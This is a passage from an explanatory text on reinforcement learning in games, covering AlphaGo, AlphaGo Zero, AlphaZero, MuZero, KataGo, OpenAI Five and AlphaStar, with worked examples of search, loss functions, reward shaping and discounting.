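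AlphaGo puzzled commentators by making moves that gave away points. In a blog post during the match, Irpan (2016) explained that a game program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. This follows from the reward, which was +1 for any win and −1 for any loss. A move that wins by one point 95% of the time has a value of 0.9, while a move that wins by 30 points 85% of the time has a value of 0.7. AlphaGo's small margins were therefore poor evidence of how close the games were.

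### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably came from the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. If so, the search selected the move despite its very low prior probability, because simulations that included it returned good evaluations.

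AlphaGo won after 211 moves. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said the program had been confident of victory from the midway point, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) called move 37 decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

The move is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy its human examples. Reward made this possible through the value network, which learned from the results of self-play and could rate a position highly even if human players rarely reached it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that one move persuaded him AlphaGo was creative.

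It is harder to establish whether move 37 won the game, because AlphaGo made about a hundred moves and the result alone doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. A better test would be to play the position out many times with move 37 and many times with the best alternative, as Tesauro did with TD-Gammon's new opening. A low probability is not a sign of quality either, since strong players also avoid terrible moves.

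How creative move 37 was depends on the definition of creativity. If finding a good and unexpected move within fixed rules is enough, it is a strong candidate. Hassabis writes that what he calls true original invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules, the reward and the set of legal moves, and its training could not have led it to change them.

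### Move 78

In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he played move 78, an unexpected move in the centre. Google put the chance of this move being played at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's account that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

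A low prior could explain why the search had not prepared for Lee's move 78, but not why AlphaGo replied badly, because by then it was searching from the new position and that prior no longer mattered. The program must also have misjudged the moves that could follow, either because the value network misrated the resulting positions or because the search spent too little time on the important lines. The 70% estimate is consistent with both explanations.

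Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and concluded that move 78 did not actually work and that AlphaGo could have answered it (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). A forum post by wineandgolover, in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, offers weaker support. The writer, who was not there, relays a June 2016 talk in which Aja Huang of DeepMind reportedly said that a newer AlphaGo found the correct reply. If Redmond is right, a move can be as improbable as move 37 and win the game while still being unsound. Judging move 37 therefore requires analysing the position, because neither its rarity nor AlphaGo's win shows that it was good.

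## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero: learning without human games

AlphaGo's networks and playouts all depended on human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and used no human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, whereas the earlier programs had used a simulator of the game to work them out.

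### Search inside the training loop

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes in the board and produces a probability for every move, $p$, and a value $v$ between −1 and +1 for the player to move. AlphaGo trained its policy network first and used it in search afterwards. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training, and its network learned to reproduce the results of that search.

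In every position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search with the current network and chooses its move from the visit counts. These counts usually favour stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, because the search looks ahead. When the game ends, the program has two training targets for each position: the search's probabilities, $\pi$, and the winner, $z$. Training adjusts the network so that its own probabilities, computed without search, move closer to $\pi$ and it predicts $z$ more accurately. The better network then guides the next search, which produces better targets.

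The search works much like AlphaGo's, but without playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network's value is the only evaluation.

### A search with three candidate moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every evaluation below a given move returns the same value, and that the exploration constant in the selection formula is 1. After 100 simulations the search has these results:

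| Move | Prior $P$ | Average value $Q$ | Visits $N$ | Training target $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |

The network gave A a higher prior probability than B, but the positions after B turned out better, so B received three quarters of the visits. The selection formula now gives A a score of $0 + 0.6 \times 10/25 = 0.24$ and B a score of $0.2 + 0.3 \times 10/76 \approx 0.24$. C has 0.20. Another visit to A would lower A's score much more than another visit to B would lower B's, so B will keep getting most of the simulations.

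The training target is each move's share of the visits. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the program also picks its move at random, using these shares as probabilities, so it would play A about a quarter of the time. After that, it plays the most visited move.

REINFORCE would have trained the network only on the move played, using only the game's result. Here the target covers all three moves and favours B whichever move the program plays and whoever wins. But the target depends on the network's own value estimates, so if the network overrates the positions after B, the search will wrongly favour B, and training will strengthen the mistake until the results of finished games correct the estimates.

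### The loss function

The training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a single number, the *loss*:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value prediction. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player to move won, the term is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. If that player lost, it is $(-1 - 0.1)^2 = 1.21$. Over many similar positions, the prediction that minimises this error is the average result.

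The second term, the *cross-entropy*, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies the logarithm of each probability by the corresponding target, adds the products and reverses the sign. In the example this gives

$$-(0.24\ln 0.6 + 0.75\ln 0.3 + 0.01\ln 0.1) \approx 1.05$$

If the network learned to output 24%, 75% and 1%, the term would fall to about 0.60, its minimum for this target. The penalty is largest when the network gives a tiny probability to a move that the search visited often.

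The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, multiplied by a constant, $c$, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. This discourages large weights and makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

A program that learns from its own searches could keep missing a good move because the move's prior probability is too low. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the start of each search. The search could still reject a move whose prior the noise had raised.

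DeepMind also tested each new version of the network, and used it to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version. The standard error over 400 games between equal players is 2.5 percentage points, so a new version that was no stronger would rarely pass.

### Three days and forty days

The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations they had not known. It was slow to learn *ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, although people learn them in their first few lessons.

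AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised processors (TPUs), and AlphaGo Lee used 48.

That score is weak evidence about the effect of dropping human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs by training them on the same self-play games. The new type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to winning 99.9% of games, so the new design alone could have produced a score close to 100–0.

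A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed inputs and playouts. Master is therefore a closer comparison than AlphaGo Lee, though a single run of each program can't establish that the human material made Master weaker.

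In the final tournament, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master had 4,858. When AlphaGo Zero's network played its most probable move without any search, its rating was 3,055. That is close to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144 with search, so the network had learned much of what the searches found during training. But search still added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

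### The network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games to predict the human player's move and the winner. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the network from the three-day self-play run predicted 49.0%. But when each network guided a search, the self-play version was winning within its first 24 hours of training.

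Predicting human moves is a poor measure of playing strength, because a network's accuracy falls when it chooses a better move than the professional did. It is less clear which network predicts winners better. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, but the paper's table gives it the higher error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the self-play network.

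The experiment compared two complete training methods that differed in more than the source of their games. The KGS games came from amateurs, and AlphaGo Zero played about 30 times as many games as DeepMind had collected from KGS for the original AlphaGo. The human records also gave only one move for each position, while the search gave a probability for every possible move. Imitating this collection worked much worse than learning from search, but a larger collection of stronger games might have narrowed the gap. Master started from human games and still reached superhuman play, beating the best professionals.

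### AlphaZero in three games

Go suited AlphaGo Zero's network particularly well because a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears on the board, and the rules don't change when the board is rotated. Chess suits it less well, since pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many well-played games end in draws. In shogi, a player can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

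*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero without the parts specific to Go. AlphaZero predicted the average result, with a draw counting as 0, instead of the probability of winning. It did not use rotated or reflected boards, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much training data. It also dropped the 55% test and generated games with the latest network. The settings were the same for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps. A separate network was trained from random weights for each game, so AlphaZero did not use what it learned in chess to play shogi.

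AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and 16 newer ones to update the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours, but a single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the same games.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish scored positions quickly with a hand-written formula, as Deep Blue had done, while AlphaZero used far more computation on each position and was more selective about which ones it examined.

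### The dispute over Stockfish

DeepMind first announced the chess result in a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing 72.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the conditions had handicapped his program. Both sides had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for saving time on easy moves for critical ones. It ran 64 parallel threads with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which Romstad considered far too little. The version was also a year old. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no library of opening moves, and that the two programs ran on hardware too different for an equal match.

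The paper in *Science* reported a 1,000-game match that answered most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches by a large margin against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library.

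The criticisms seem to have been partly justified. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.5% in the second, so its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. The two scores differ by almost three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the second match also used a newly trained AlphaZero, so the match conditions may not account for the whole drop.

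The hardware still differed, because AlphaZero used four TPUs as well as 44 cores. Stockfish could not have run on TPUs, and there is no agreed way to compare the computing power of the two kinds of processor. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so a moderate hardware advantage would not explain the result.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, but people gave them the complete rules of each game. The rules specified which moves were legal, what position each move would produce, when the game was over and who had won. The search used these rules at every step to work out the positions in its tree, which the network then evaluated. The programs therefore had a perfect simulator, which is usually not available in robotics or chemistry.

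People also chose how to present the board to the network. AlphaGo Zero's input was a stack of 19 by 19 grids showing each player's stones in the current position and the previous seven, plus one grid showing which colour was to move. The network's layers were designed to detect local patterns on these grids. DeepMind tuned the search settings in a preliminary training run and again for the 40-day run. The claim to have used no human knowledge is therefore about strategy, in that nobody told the program which shapes were strong or which openings were sound.

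### MuZero's learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator inside the search with a learned model. The model has three parts. The *representation function* turns the board, or the recent Atari screens, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The *dynamics function* predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and a possible action. The *prediction function* turns any hidden state into move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network.

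MuZero considers a sequence of three moves by applying the dynamics function three times, without computing the actual boards. Its hidden states don't have to resemble boards. In training, the model receives a position from a recorded game and the five actions that followed. At each step, its move probabilities are trained to match those of the search, its value to match the eventual result, and, in Atari, its predicted reward to match the points scored. The model learns whatever helps with these predictions and can ignore the rest of the screen.

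MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network evaluating each position. Its training searches in Go took about a tenth of a second, but its model of the game was accurate enough for it to play as well as AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, at up to ten seconds per move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero needed no knowledge of the rules, which is true of the future positions it considered in its search. It planned without a simulator and learned from experience to give almost no probability to illegal moves in those positions. But it still needed an environment in which to play a vast number of games. A program that implemented the rules ran every self-play game, listed the legal moves in the current position and determined the result.

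The Atari experiments also tested whether search is a good source of training targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with the kind of action-value learning used in DQN, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. This test isolates the effect of the training method better than any comparison between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo, though it covers only one game.

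A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searched positions from old games again with the latest network, which gave it fresh training targets without new play. With 200 million frames per game, its median Atari score was 731% of the human reference, compared with 431% for the best earlier method at that amount of experience. But search could not make up for missing rewards, and the standard MuZero still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after training on 20 billion frames per game.

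### Leela Zero, KataGo and the cost of training

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero, so other groups rebuilt it from the published description. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Leela Zero, a public project started by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, spread the self-play over volunteers' computers for several years. Both learned to play Go at a very high level, which is good evidence that the method did not depend on undisclosed details of DeepMind's system.

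KataGo showed that much of the computation used in earlier self-play training was avoidable. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo's final network took about 74 GPU-years to train, roughly 50 times as much, and KataGo beat it in three 400-game matches, winning between 60% and 64% of the games in each. Wu also estimates that KataGo needed about a tenth of Leela Zero's computation. This estimate is rougher because some of Leela Zero's records are missing, early bugs slowed its training, and it used some games from ELF's networks.

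Wu says AlphaZero's Go run took 41 TPU-years. This is hard to reconcile with the 13 days reported in *Science*, since 5,000 TPUs running for 13 days would use about 178 TPU-years. KataGo used a small fraction of either amount, although years on different processors are not strictly comparable.

KataGo saved computation partly by varying the length of its searches. Each game gives the value estimate only one result to learn from, however long the searches are, so it learns best from many games with short searches. The move probabilities need long searches, because a short one rarely departs from the network's first choice. At the start of training, KataGo used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, and learned move probabilities only from the long searches. This averages 225 simulations per move, so the same computation produces more than twice as many games as using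 600 on every move.

KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game and the final score. If a player loses because one corner collapses, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership prediction produces a large error in that corner and small ones elsewhere. Wu argues that this improves credit assignment across the board and within the network, rather than over time. In shorter test runs, a version without these predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

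KataGo's inputs also included some knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero had to discover, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Removing these inputs, along with two minor shortcuts for ending games, raised the training time by a factor of about 1.55. The speedups from all the improvements Wu tested multiply to about nine, or about 3.6 without the ownership and score predictions and the Go inputs. AlphaGo Zero's method could work without human knowledge of Go, but a little of that knowledge considerably reduced training time.

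The savings may differ in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training with limited hardware, notes that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may not be the same in chess as in Go. KataGo's later networks also took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as much as the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which showed that specially trained opponents could defeat KataGo.

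### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program that learns without human examples may find ideas that people have missed, but it stores them as patterns of numbers in its network. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from the chess version of AlphaZero and teach them to strong players. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to concepts, and kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

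The concepts had no names or written explanations, so the researchers taught them through chess positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), describes a three-phase study of four top grandmasters. The players first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and finally attempted new positions. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the last phase than in the first.

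This suggests that self-play found chess knowledge that experts can learn, but the evidence is preliminary. The study had only four players and no control group that practised on ordinary positions. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or just to expect the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. The study also measured only their agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, so it doesn't show whether they would win more games.

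## StarCraft II and Dota 2: long games with hidden information

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, so AlphaZero could search from the exact position. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. In 2019 two systems reached a professional level in these games without searching ahead during play. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II.

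### What changes from Go

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, or *hero*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical game lasts 45 minutes and runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 in Go. It chose each action from between 8,000 and 80,000 options, depending on the hero, while a Go player has about 250.

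StarCraft II is a war game, usually between two players, that lasts about ten minutes. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. A single action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again, so there are about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

Numbers this large make tree search difficult, and hidden information makes it harder because a search would have to consider the many arrangements of enemy units that fit what the player has seen. Simulation is also slow. OpenAI (2018) noted that Dota 2's rules take milliseconds to compute for each frame, while chess and Go programs need nanoseconds.

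Both systems therefore used a policy network to choose each action directly. The networks contained an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, so the choice of action could depend on an enemy that was visible a minute earlier.

### OpenAI Five: policy gradients at scale

OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned by self-play. It played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Five copies of one network, with about 159 million weights, controlled the five heroes.

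The training method was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a form of the policy-gradient update. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%, in one round of updates. This reduces the risk that one unusual batch of games will ruin the policy. The network also estimated values, which served as the baseline.

The system used an already standard method at a new scale. In June 2018 it played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day, or about two million 45-minute games. By April 2019 training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.) This total covers only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the actions.

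Some of this computation went into adapting the agent to design changes during training. About every two weeks, OpenAI changed the network, the game version or the available actions, and carried over the old weights. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. Training took 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

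### The shaped reward

OpenAI Five received a reward for winning and many smaller rewards for events that usually help a team win. OpenAI's researchers chose the reward weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
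| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which also earn reward, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill keeps the total from being too high.

OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. Before this scaling, destroying a barracks earns 6 and winning earns 5. After 30 minutes the factor is 0.216, so a barracks earns about 1.3 and a win still earns 5. Without the factor, training would have concentrated on the end of the game, when heroes are powerful and collect rewards much faster.

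OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise the two teams, both controlled by the same policy, could have learned to collect gold without fighting each other.

A further setting, *team spirit*, determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

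Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value made it easier to learn the effects of each hero's own actions, while a high value rewarded sacrifices for the team.

Hand-written rewards can go wrong. In an early version, a bug gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, an achievement in the game. One mathematical form of reward shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but Berner and colleagues followed it only loosely, so the guarantee did not apply.

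OpenAI tested training without most of these rewards. In a simpler one-against-one version of Dota, an agent rewarded only on whether it won or lost trained about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best one-against-one program. In a small test of the five-player game, an agent trained without the intermediate rewards still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more experience. Neither test shows whether a full-scale run could have beaten the champions without intermediate rewards.

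### A half-life of 46 seconds, then five minutes

With 20,000 decisions in a game, even a discount rate close to 1 can make the result almost irrelevant to early decisions. A reward loses half its value after $n$ decisions, where

$$\gamma^n = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

OpenAI Five made a decision every 4/30 of a second, or 0.133 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.998$, $n$ is about 346 decisions, which gives a half-life of 46 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.9997$, $n$ is about 2,310 and the half-life is 308 seconds, or just over five minutes. OpenAI moved from the lower value to the higher one during its 2018 training run.

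| Discount rate $\gamma$ | Half-life in decisions | Half-life in game time | Value left 20 minutes before the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 9 seconds | Practically zero |
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | Less than 0.00001% |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5.1 minutes | 6.7% |
| 0.999841 | 4,359 | 9.7 minutes | 24% |

The last row corresponds to the longest setting in the 2019 paper. Berner and colleagues describe it as a *horizon* of 840 seconds, using the formula $H = 0.133/(1-\gamma)$. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value, so a horizon is about 1.44 times as long as a half-life.

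With a half-life of 46 seconds, an agent learns mostly from the gold and kills it can get soon. In Dota 2, giving these up is often worthwhile. A team that groups together to attack a tower collects less gold for several minutes, but may gain control of that part of the map. The longer half-life gave such plans more weight. It also added noise, because each return depended on many more later events, so it made sense to begin with a shorter half-life.

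Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, which had a three-minute horizon, with different horizons. Longer horizons, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, produced higher win rates, with smaller gains at the top of the range. This is good evidence that rewards several minutes away improved the agent's decisions. But the agent still received intermediate rewards, so the test doesn't show that the method could have learned which decisions led to a win or loss several minutes later from the final result alone.

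Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games this long to require new methods, such as splitting a task into subtasks that the system learns separately. OpenAI later wrote that the main improvement it had needed was scale.

### The match with OG and the public games

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two games are very little evidence about which side was stronger, since an evenly matched team would win both 25% of the time.

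Five days later OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether players could exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. Most opponents were presumably much weaker than OG, so the results mainly show that ordinary players rarely found a way to win. Only 29 teams beat it, some more than once.

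### AlphaStar: imitation before reward

AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game, as in Go, with no discounting. Human games gave AlphaStar most of the guidance that OpenAI Five got from its shaped reward.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why they thought this necessary. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training will make it less likely to build them. It would discover that aircraft can be useful only if it happened to build them and fly them well over thousands of steps.

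DeepMind therefore began with supervised learning on 971,000 recorded games between players in the top 22%. This network, trained without reward, ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning started from its weights and continued to use human data in two ways.

Training penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network, and gave it extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a randomly chosen human game. One of these rewards compared the first 20 buildings and units AlphaStar constructed, in order, with those in the human game. It measured the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Each extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, and AlphaStar also practised without a prescribed strategy. It chose its own strategy in its ranked games against people.

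Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army. A program that does nothing is rated zero, so the ratings are not comparable with AlphaGo's.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reward only, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reward | 936 |
| Reward, starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| As above, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
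| As above, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was extremely weak, since even the game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418. Training by reward added only 84 points when human games supplied just the starting weights, but 604 when they also guided the later training. The human data seems to have helped mainly by keeping useful strategies in use long enough for AlphaStar to improve them. But the runs were shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't establish that learning from scratch was impossible.

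Hidden information also affected the value function, because a player can appear to be losing when the enemy is in an even weaker position that the player can't see. During training, AlphaStar's value function received information about both sides, while its policy received only what its own side could see. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. AlphaStar didn't use the value function in actual play, so it had no access to the opponent's hidden information there.

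DeepMind also added a rule to stop later mistakes from counting against earlier good decisions. The learner learned from the actual course of the game as long as the actions turned out at least as well as expected. At the first action that turned out worse, it used the value estimate in place of the rest of the game. The rule raised the win rate in the same kind of test from 73% to 82%.

### Why self-play goes round in circles

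In Go, a new version that beats the last one will usually beat the older ones too. StarCraft II is more like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose, as a simplification, that an early attack beats investing in the economy, investing beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack. An agent that starts with early attacks and trains against itself will learn to defend, then to invest, and then to attack early again. It returns to its original strategy even though each version beats the one before.

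One remedy is to play against all past versions, but this wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar chose each past opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is its probability of beating that opponent. If $p = 2$ and it beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games.

DeepMind combined this with a *league* of 12 agents that trained at the same time. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races (types of army), trained to beat all opponents. They spent part of their time on ordinary self-play and the rest mostly playing difficult past opponents. Three *main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Even an exploiter's strategy that was useless against most opponents could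 force a main agent to fix a weakness. Training lasted 44 days with 32 TPUs per agent, and the league stored almost 900 past versions of the agents.

Among the stored versions of all the league's agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. In the smaller experiments, plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, almost the same as the 1,540 of the version that also played past opponents. But its win rate against the past opponent it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other version. An average rating can therefore hide that an agent has forgotten how to beat an old strategy. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824 Elo.

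### Grandmaster, under new limits

An early AlphaStar had played two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018 and won all ten games. The conditions made this result less impressive than the score suggests. AlphaStar had access to everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. It was also less restricted in how often it could act, it could play only one map and one race, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

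The final version used a camera view and could carry out at most 22 different actions in five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw, and looked at the game only every 370 milliseconds on average. It averaged slightly more effective actions per minute, as measured by the game, than its human opponents, but its peaks were much lower. TLO judged the new conditions very fair, though he was by then a member of the project and a co-author of the paper.

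Counting actions understates a computer's advantage, because a program can also place each action precisely. But speed alone does not explain AlphaStar's strength. When the researchers halved the limit on its actions in the smaller experiment, its rating fell only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that faster agents spent their training perfecting small fights instead of learning a range of strategies. These ratings come from games against other agents, so they do not show how much speed helped against people.

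AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official European server and won 61 of its last 90 games. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its best rating was 6,275, close to the 6,336 that the professional player TLO averaged in recent games. AlphaStar was therefore playing at a professional level, but these results don't show that it was better than the best humans.

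DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the AlphaStar system as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any game restrictions. The system played StarCraft II under the full rules, but it used a separate network for each race and played on four of the seven maps then in use.

OpenAI Five played a more limited game. It used 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules determined what equipment it bought and which abilities it improved. It received the state of the game as numbers, all at once, so it didn't have to look around the map. Its average reaction time rose from 80 milliseconds in 2018 to 217 by 2019, close to the typical human figure of 250.

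The small set of heroes may have helped OpenAI Five in its match with OG. Teams take turns choosing heroes before the game, and OpenAI had estimated the system's chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of line-ups. After OG's first choice in the opening game, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. It was based on games between copies of OpenAI Five, so it measured the strength of the line-ups and did not account for any difference in skill.

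People could also find weaknesses in the programs through practice. When one test player began to beat OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program consistently, OpenAI varied the properties of the units more widely in training, and the player started to lose. AlphaStar's anonymous games did not test for this kind of weakness, because its opponents had no chance to study it.

### Stratego: a later result at low cost

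Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. An opponent can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, whereas an opponent in Texas hold'em poker has only 1,326 possible hands.

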